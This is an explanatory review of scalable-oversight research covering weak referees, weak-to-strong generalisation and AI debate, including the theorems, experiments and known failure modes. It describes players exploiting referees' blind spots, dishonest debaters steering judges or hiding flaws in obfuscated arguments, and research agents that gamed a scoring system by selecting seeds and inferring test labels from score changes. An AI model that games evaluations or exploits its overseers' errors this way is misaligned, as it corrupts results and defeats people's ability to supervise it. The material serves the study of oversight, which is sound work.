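The proof assumes that the developer chooses the answers to label at random and that the referee is right at least half the time. It doesn't apply when checking answers is so easy that a less capable referee can be more accurate than the player. A referee that makes half as many mistakes as the player could cut the labels needed by up to a factor of four. But when Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on two common benchmarks, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B.

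Without correction, a referee can rank players in the wrong order. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the referee marks players against its own answers, and each player gets right everything that the referee gets right. Any additional question a player gets right is then one the referee got wrong, so the player loses a mark for it, and the best player comes last.

### Why an accurate referee can be a poor teacher

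A referee that never ranks two answers wrongly may still be of little use in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the player is likely to write. The minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long.

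Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores a player's answers, because it depends only on which of two answers scores higher. A reward model could rank a player's fluent answers perfectly but score them all between 0.80 and 0.81, because it uses nearly all of its scale to separate gibberish from fluent text. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a player far more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. Their proof covers a simplified player in which every possible answer has its own adjustable probability. In experiments with real language models, including Razin and colleagues' training of Pythia-2.8B, more accurate reward models also sometimes produced worse players.

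The right reward model therefore depends on the player. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reward variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that the referee accepts. A perfect grader gives a variance of 0.25 for a player that is right half the time, but only about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. GRPO should partly offset this drop because it divides by the spread of each group's rewards, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

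A wide spread of scores isn't always good. *Discretizing Reward Models* shows that when a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, players can learn to exploit the difference.

### What to check before training, and what the checks miss

The most useful check is to have the referee judge a few thousand of the player's answers to the problems it will train on. Comparing the referee's verdicts with gold labels for some of these answers shows which kinds of wrong answer it accepts. The developer can then count how often the player already writes each kind. Known tricks such as "{" don't need gold labels, because they are wrong on every problem. The same sample shows whether the referee accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, in which case the player would learn little. A developer who plans to add a critic can also test whether the critic judges these answers better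 than the referee does.

Such a sample can easily miss a rare pattern. A pattern that doesn't appear in 4,000 answers could still make up as much as 0.075% of the player's answers. In runs as short as those of Lyu and colleagues, that is too rare to matter. But in a run that scores a million answers, the pattern could be rewarded up to 750 times, and in their experiments exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewards.

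Exposure also doesn't predict where training will end up. In four of the two-pattern runs, the player at first mostly wrote the pattern that the referee accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, another pattern can become more common only if the referee accepts it even more often.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to predict than planted tricks. Lyu and colleagues excluded any answer that contained real mathematical work, but nearly all the wrong answers accepted in Wang's experiment contained such work. Wang tried to use AUC and similar measures to predict the damage, but the results were inconclusive. Checking the player before training also can't reveal a strategy it hasn't yet developed. A sample of the first answers from Liu and colleagues' Llama player, for example, would probably not have contained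 the text that later fooled GPT-4.1.

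## How much can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The improvement ranges from slight to almost as large as training on correct labels would give, depending on the task, what the strong model already knows and the kind of mistakes in the labels. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on a weak referee, but the strong model in these experiments only imitates a fixed set of labels, while a player earns reward for whatever its referee accepts.

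### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Working at OpenAI, they let a small model stand in for the people and a large one for the future model. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model, called the supervisor, on gold labels for half of a dataset.
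2. Have the supervisor label the other half, mistakes included, and train the large model, called the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

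Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, or 60%, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A recovery of 0% would mean the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% would mean it did as well as if it had trained on gold labels.

This measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a chance difference of one percentage point is enough to move the result from no recovery to full recovery.

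### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest with about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task, and the size of the gap between the supervisor and the stronger model affected each kind differently.

On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when it was very wide. The share rose with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half, so a wide gap did no harm here.

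The opposite happened in chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. Students recovered over 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing under the smallest supervisors. Some students played worse than the same model did without training on the labels.

The third task, reward modeling, was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much weaker than the student. This result matters most here because reward models are referees.

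Burns and colleagues found partial remedies for the weak results. In chess, crossing the gap in several small steps helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without telling it which response people had preferred. This raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

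### Letting the student disagree

Their most successful remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. The extra term pulls it towards its own current answer as well, so that the target becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The training target combines the supervisor's label, which is a probability, with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight on the student's answer, α, ends at 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student leans towards "correct", the target at that weight is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student then moves further towards "correct", despite the supervisor's low probability. α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels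 have the most influence early on.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because reinforcing the student's own predictions helps only if they are more accurate than its supervisor's. The method also assumes a known balance of right and wrong answers, which makes it hard to use on tasks with more than a few possible labels.

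### Why a student can beat its teacher

One reason is that the student's earlier training has already covered much of what it needs. A model trained on a great deal of text has probably formed some internal representation of whether an answer to a science question is right. The labels only have to train it to report correctness, not teach it the science. On many of the language tasks in the OpenAI experiments, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full training, so this knowledge was not hard to bring out.

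The student's task may have been too easy, because the pre-training text probably contained similar questions with good human answers. Nobody will have written down the answers to problems that only a superhuman model can solve. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student used features from a model that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap. This suggests that a student can also draw on knowledge that nobody gave it explicitly, at least in image classification.

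The other reason is that a student can fail to copy its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did, although training pushed them all to agree. How much a student gains from this depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers, keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same but changing the kind of error:

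- When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, the student could reproduce its errors and ended up hardly more accurate.
- When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Random errors in a supervisor's labels do little harm. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, most of the labels on any group of similar questions are still right, so a student that can't memorise each question does best by giving the correct answer. But if the supervisor mislabels all the longest questions, the student can learn the rule that long questions have the opposite answer. When the researchers planted errors of this kind, students learned them quickly.

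The student eventually learns even its supervisor's ordinary errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the gap was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. When the gap was narrow, it usually kept rising. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires gold labels. The curve resembles the overoptimisation seen in players, but here the student is learning mistakes that were already in its labels.

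### A theorem about disagreement

If a student improves by refusing to copy errors, its disagreement with the supervisor should indicate how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for models that predict numbers:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared distances from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels.

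Suppose two questions both have the true answer 1. The supervisor labels them 1.2 and 0.6, so its mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10. The student's representation treats the questions as equivalent, so it has to give both the same answer. The answer that best fits the labels is their average, 0.9, which has an error of 0.01. The student's misfit, the mean squared difference between its answers and the supervisor's labels, is 0.09, which equals the drop in error from 0.10 to 0.01.

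If the supervisor instead labels both questions 0.6, the student can match the labels perfectly. The misfit is then 0, and the student has the same error as its supervisor, 0.16. The student could correct the first pair of labels because their errors pointed in different directions, but it has no way to detect an error that both labels share.

The proof is geometric. The student chooses the function closest to the labels from those it can learn, which include the truth. The lines from the student to the labels and to the truth then meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

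The result assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can learn, that any blend of two learnable functions is also learnable, and that the student finds the best possible fit to the labels. The second assumption holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer, but not in general when it changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with extra error terms, if the student can only come close to the truth and sees a limited number of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes the assumption about blends.

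Misfit is attractive to developers because they can measure it without gold labels. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, it closely matched the actual gain. But disagreement is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. A student that could give only one answer to every question would often disagree with its supervisor but learn nothing useful.

### Newer results and automated research

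Later methods have recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report recovering up to 100% of it with some models on two mathematics benchmarks.

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a student with 4 billion in predicting which chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

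The 97% is probably somewhat inflated. The agents never saw the test labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, while others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. The agents exploited the scoring system much as players exploit a referee, even though it scored them against gold labels.

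Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

The agents' methods also change what "learning from a weaker supervisor" means. One method that recovered 93% of the gap first searched the student's internal activations, without any labels, for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. It then used the weak labels to identify which end of that direction was "better" and to help decide which examples to trust, so most of the knowledge came from the student. The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet used the student's own preferences to correct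 the labels. They attributed its failure to those preferences being too faint, perhaps because they had not asked Sonnet for them in the right way.

### Adding debate to the labels

Developers can also try to improve the labels before the student sees them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers to each question. They trained four 7-billion-parameter supervisors on gold labels with debates attached, using a different set of debates for each supervisor. The supervisors then labelled new questions, and a 14-billion-parameter student trained on the average of their labels.

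| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | Gap recovered, ordinary labels | Gap recovered, debate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 76% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

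The student's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point or less, despite the large shares recovered, because the supervisor was so close to the ceiling. The 70% recovered on the preference task means very little, because guessing would score about 50% and even the model trained on gold labels scored only 50.8%, which left almost no gap to recover.

Debate with one supervisor instead of four also helped little, improving the student by at most 0.2 points over ordinary labels. Four supervisors that had all read the same debates were hardly better than one, so the benefit seems to come from combining different sets of arguments. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, gave no consistent improvement over ordinary labels.

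*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already tried debate on SciQ, with a weak model reading both sides' final arguments before labelling each answer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their models were close in size and that their method is expensive. Their results are a reason to test debate across a wider gap but don't show it would help there.

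### Imitating labels and optimising against a referee

A student has no influence over which examples its supervisor labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong in some peculiar way, that share stays at 1% however long the student trains. But a player writes the answers that its referee scores, so a mistake that earns reward becomes more common with every update.

A student learning from a fixed set of labelled answers would have learned nothing from the lone "{" that fooled several referees, because that answer was so rare before training. But a player that wrote it often enough to begin with could come to give it as its usual answer. A student also has to learn a pattern in its supervisor's errors before it can copy them, while a player only has to produce one error that the referee accepts and then repeat it.

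Still, the student's main advantage carries over. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the player trained on its referee's verdicts alone peaked at 72.6%. The referee itself solved 66.7% of the problems, and the player reached 77.3% when trained on gold labels. Taking those figures as the supervisor's score and the ceiling, the player trained on verdicts recovered 5.9 of 10.6 points, or about 56% of the gap. That is similar to the better results on OpenAI's language tasks, although the player didn't keep the gain.

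A supervisor's systematic errors can harm the training of both a student that learns from its labels and a player trained against it. If the supervisor tends to mark long answers as correct, the student will learn to do the same, and the player will learn to write long answers.

Weak-to-strong training could also produce a better referee. A developer could train a large model on a small model's verdicts, then use the large model to judge players of its own size. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies this idea to models that score individual steps of biological reasoning, and selects the most useful of the noisy labels to train on. The new referee would be as large as the player, but it might inherit the small model's systematic errors, and the player would be rewarded for finding them. Burns and colleagues did not train a player against their reward models, and they left the question of whether such models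 can withstand optimisation to future work.

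## Why might opposing players help a weaker referee?

An honest opposing player can help a weaker referee by finding the flaw in an answer, so that the referee only has to judge that one point. In theory, this lets a referee settle questions far beyond its own ability. But it fails if the honest player can't find the flaw or the referee misjudges it.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose two players, whom the theory papers call Alice and Bob, are asked to add up 1,024 numbers. They can do this reliably, but the referee can only look up one number or do one addition at a time and can't reliably add up the whole list. The true total is 51,200, and Alice claims it is 51,230.

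Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. The referee checks that her two subtotals add up to her total. If they do, at least one must be wrong, because the true subtotals add up to 51,200. Bob names a half with a wrong subtotal, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. However she divides the extra 30, every split that passes the referee's check leaves at least one wrong subtotal.

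| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | True total | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 51,230 | 51,200 | 1–512 |
| 2 | 1–512 | 25,510 | 25,480 | 257–512 |
| 3 | 257–512 | 12,810 | 12,780 | 385–512 |
| 4–9 | 385–512, narrowing to 389–392 | 30 too high each time | | 389–390 in round 9 |
| 10 | 389–390 | 139 | 109 | 390 |

After ten rounds, only the 390th number is left, and Alice has committed to a value of 92. The referee looks it up, finds 62 and rules for Bob. The referee has done ten additions and one look-up, whereas adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would need only 20 rounds.

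If Alice had given the true total, she could also have given true subtotals throughout. Whichever half Bob named, the debate would have ended at a number she had stated correctly, so she would have won. The true answer therefore wins whichever player defends it, and training on the verdicts should push both players towards it. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with an opponent did reduce exploitation.

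Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used the same halving to count prime numbers in OpenAI's 2018 proposal. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it, and Bob names the half where her count is wrong. At the end, the referee only has to test whether one number is prime. The method also works for a long simulation that involves no chance. The players narrow their disagreement to one step, and the referee checks it.

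Most questions don't come as a list, but players can still narrow down what they disagree about. In another of OpenAI's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. They follow this single line of argument without comparing the beaches or the weather. If both argue as well as possible, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. OpenAI compares this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good, even for a spectator who couldn't have judged them.

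### What the theorem promises

OpenAI's theorem uses three standard classes of problem to compare what a referee can settle with one adviser to what it can settle with two opponents. In the definitions of these classes, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, the usual rough test of whether a computation is feasible.

- P contains the problems that the referee can solve by itself in polynomial time.
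- NP contains the problems where an adviser can hand over evidence for a "yes" that the referee can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is evidence of this kind.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who wins a Go position under perfect play, with a limit on the number of turns, is one of them.

By the theorem, debate with optimal play and polynomially many moves lets a polynomial-time referee decide any problem in PSPACE. With a single adviser who presents evidence, the same referee can decide only problems in NP. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

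The proof is short. Call the question q and the referee's final check H. With one adviser, the referee accepts if some piece of evidence x passes the check:

there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts

With an opponent, the evidence also has to survive every possible objection y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". Earlier work had shown that any problem in PSPACE can be written this way, with polynomially many layers. Alice makes the "there is" moves, Bob makes the "for every" moves, and the referee runs H only after they have finished.

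A single adviser can show the referee that something exists, such as a factor of a number, but can't easily show that something doesn't exist, such as a fatal flaw in a plan. An opponent who wants to win would have pointed out such a flaw, so the referee can learn something from the opponent's failure to find one.

A referee can also solve any problem in PSPACE by asking a single adviser random questions, but this is one of the classical theorems that fail when the answer depends on human judgement. OpenAI presented its own theorem as an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

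### What the argument assumes

OpenAI's central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Only experiments can settle whether that is true in any particular setting. The list example shows what else has to be true.

The players have to be evenly matched. If Bob adds less reliably than Alice, he may name a half whose subtotal is correct and lose a debate he should have won. Self-play helps because both players are copies of one model. But the theorem assumes optimal play, which requires training to find the best arguments for each side. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists "exploration guarantees", meaning some assurance that training has tried enough strategies, among the things debate would need.

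The referee must be able to judge the last step. Narrowing a dispute down to a single number doesn't help a referee that can't read numbers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this idea to Irving and Askell (2019), who argued that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Above that level, the theory sets no limit on how much more capable the players may be. OpenAI expected that trained models could do most of the judging and wouldn't need to be as capable as the players, because it assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

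The referee also has to stick to the disputed point and be right about it. Under OpenAI's rules, a player loses if the opponent refutes any one of its arguments, however convincing the others were. Without that rule, the players would have to cover every argument and the debate would no longer be short. OpenAI worried that human judges might find the rule unnatural. The rule also fits poorly with a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, where one can fail without affecting the conclusion much. OpenAI suggested that players state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the player overstated it.

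### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the best-known objection to debate, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest player can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that nobody, including that player, can tell which one is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a number of about 600 digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows from quick tests that it isn't prime, but the tests don't reveal the factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor up to its square root, roughly 2^1,024. When Bob disputes this, she splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.

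One of those claims is false, just as one of the subtotals was. The last step is also easy, since the referee can check whether a given number is a factor with one division. But Bob can't tell which half to name without finding the factor, and no known method could find it in a reasonable time. If he guesses in each of about 1,024 rounds, his chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 2^1,024. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so hiding it took her no effort.

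In this case, Bob could show the referee the quick test, but many questions have no such test. An experienced engineer may be fairly sure that a design is unsafe and still be unable to find the faulty step in a thousand-step argument that it is safe.

Changing the rules doesn't solve this. If Bob can win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. If he has to find the flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. The referee can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one when Bob can't fault a step in either. Even if the players are equally capable, Bob's task is much harder than Alice's.

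### Limiting the honest player's work

OpenAI's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the players have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor the number. The theorem can therefore guarantee that honesty wins even when no real player could carry out the winning strategy.

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2024, removes that assumption for the honest player. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest player can win the debate in a number of steps proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest player with unlimited computing power. For a million-step problem, that is about 20 million steps, leaving aside a constant factor. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. For example, a developer training a model to write contracts could show a human rater the same small number of sentences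 from a short contract as from a very long one.

The basic technique is cross-examination. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step of an agreed procedure. Bob runs the same procedure and points to the first step where his work differs from hers. They agree on everything before that step, so the referee can settle the dispute by checking that step alone.

This requires Bob to be able to run the whole procedure. In the prime number example, the procedure searches through about 2^1,024 possible factors, so T is so large that the guarantee is useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note a related limitation, that the models must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge to be correct, given enough careful analysis. Their protocol protects an honest player from a far more powerful opponent, but it doesn't help a player refute an argument whose steps the player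 can't check.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscation by giving Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to name a false one. Alice challenges his estimates, and the debate continues on a smaller claim.

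In the prime number example, Bob could say that each half of the range is equally likely to contain the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't show that he is wrong. This puts her at a disadvantage she didn't have under the old rules.

But Bob may be equally unsure about the steps of a sound argument. The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not change the probability of the conclusion much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which have to be right. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. If he gives each one 99.99%, the conclusion rises to 90%. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is far too small for Bob to judge reliably, so the argument is unstable.

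The paper's example of a stable argument is a proposed change to a program. Alice has to supply enough tests that together they make it likely the code works, even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much.

With this requirement, the paper proves that an honest prover can always win if it finds a stable way to split the problem into solvable parts. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with about as much computation as its opponent, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

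The drawback is that some true answers may lose. Alice needs only one stable argument, but a true claim may not have one. If the only known argument for it is a long chain of steps, and Bob can't be nearly certain of any of them, an honest Alice is no better off than a dishonest one. Nobody knows how many important questions are like this.

### How much does the referee have to read?

A referee's time is limited too, especially if the referee is a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the referee needs to read. It measures this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that a referee must inspect to reach the right verdict.

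They describe the question as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer from the input. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her account or points to a gate where her output doesn't follow from its inputs. The referee reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(number of gates) bits, then reads Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

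For a circuit of about a million gates, the referee reads 23 bits. Alice writes about a million, but the referee can ignore most of them because Bob has a strong incentive to point to any mistake.

The game with the list of numbers is more like another of their protocols, in which the players trace a path through the circuit from the answer back to a single input. The referee reads the whole transcript, which is short. Its length in bits is at most the depth of the circuit plus one, which is good for shallow circuits but poor for deep ones.

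No protocol can do much better than this. A referee that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can use at most 2^ℓ different bits across all the debates it might see. If the answer depends on all 1,024 bits of an input, the referee therefore has to read at least 10. The main theorem is that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the referee needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each question length.) Letting the referee choose at random what to read doesn't improve on this.

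These results again assume players with unlimited computing power. They also assume that the referee knows the circuit, meaning how the answer should be computed, and nobody could write down a circuit for deciding whether an essay is good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead treats human judgement as a black box and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. The number of consultations is closer to what developers would want to reduce.

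Reading so little also makes every reading matter. When the verdict depends on 23 bits, one misread bit can reverse it.

### When the referee is wrong about the last step

Suppose the referee reads every number on the list correctly except number 390, which it always reads as 92 instead of 62. The debate goes as in the table, except that Alice wins. The referee is right about 99.9% of the numbers, so it would rarely make a mistake if it checked one at random. But the players decide where the debate ends, and a dishonest player who knows about the error can lead the debate there every time.

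In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) argued that debate in general is vulnerable to a judge's systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the case at more length in a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, say that paper shows such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

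OpenAI's first experiment showed signs of this. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a weak image classifier. The classifier's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels, but when a dishonest player chose half of the pixels, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. OpenAI thought the rules probably caused this. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a gap in one of its loops.

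People can be steered too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tricks such as padding and jargon moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

How much of the theory still holds depends on the kind of error the referee makes. As with a weak supervisor's labels, random errors do little harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of their 2024 result for judgements that vary at random, provided they are independent of one another. For example, if a referee misreads a number 10% of the time at random, taking the majority of seven independent readings cuts the error rate to about 0.3%. But if it always misreads number 390, it will give the same wrong answer all seven times.

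If the referee makes systematic errors, the theorems still hold but guarantee less. They define the right answer as the one the agreed procedure would give if it consulted the referee's judgement wherever it needed to. Debate still finds that answer with little work from the referee, but the answer may be false. If the referee had added up all 1,024 numbers itself, it would also have misread number 390 and arrived at 51,230. So in this example, debate is exactly as reliable as letting the referee do all the work.

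Debate can be less reliable when the players choose their own arguments. Suppose a referee would accept one in every 1,000 false arguments for some claim, even after hearing the best reply. A false argument picked at random would almost always fail, but a player that could test 10,000 independent ones in advance would almost certainly find one that works. To test them, the player would need to predict the referee's verdicts. The theory of doubly-efficient debate assumes that both players can do this, because an honest player needs the ability too. Players would learn to predict verdicts in training, from the referee's rewards.

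One response is to design the procedure so that a few wrong judgements can't decide the outcome. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how to strengthen a debate protocol this way, but presents it as only a partial remedy. The scheme includes a parameter, ε, for how much error to allow. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose its value. A referee's average error rate wouldn't be enough to set it, for the same reason that being right about 99.9% of the numbers wasn't enough. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda treats systematic human error as an open problem.

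Voudouris proposes replacing the single judge with a jury, which he also calls a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent. If each of seven jurors has a 10% chance of misjudging the disputed point, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time, the same as when one referee is asked seven times. But a dishonest player would look for a point that most jurors tend to get wrong. If each juror has a 60% chance of misjudging that point, the majority is wrong 71% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror.

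Shared errors are a particular concern when the jurors are language models. In tests by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Even models from different families can share errors, as the models on Zhou's panel did.

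## Do weaker referees judge better after reading a debate?

Weaker referees sometimes judge better after reading a debate, depending on whether they lacked information or ability. When the debaters can show a referee facts it hasn't seen, its accuracy usually rises a lot. When the referee has seen all the facts but lacks the ability to work out the answer, the gains are smaller and less reliable, and some referees get worse. In the experiments here, people or prompted models did the arguing, and nobody trained a model on the verdicts.

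### When the referee hasn't read the story

The early experiments put the referee at a disadvantage by hiding a text from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the story and reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The referee saw only the arguments and the quotations. In consultancy, the referee could question the lone speaker.

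The referees in that study were all people, and most of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, but models did all the arguing, and both people and models served as referees. The table shows how often the referees chose the right answer.

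| Study | Debaters | Referees | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The "near 50%" comes from the odds that referees gave before each debate, which were almost always close to even.

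Debate did better than consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4 as the debater. Michael and colleagues say this was partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving referees. Referees accepted wrong answers 40% of the time when a human consultant defended them, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safer than it would with a more persuasive model. GPT-4 was also bad at finding useful quotations and often repeated earlier ones.

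In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model referee that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between a referee that knew nothing about the story and one that had the whole text.

### Why hidden information is a different kind of gap

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both the debater and the strongest of their model referees. In that pairing, the debater and referee had the same ability and differed only in that the debater had read the story. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, because future models may differ from their supervisors in reasoning or some other skill.

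A referee that hasn't seen a fact can use it as soon as somebody quotes it. If the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, a debater can settle it by quoting the line in which an engineer tells him, and the referee needs no special skill to see why. But a referee that has to decide whether a program works may have every line in front of it and still miss the bug. Quoting the code would give it nothing new, so a critic has to explain why the program fails, and the referee has to follow the explanation.

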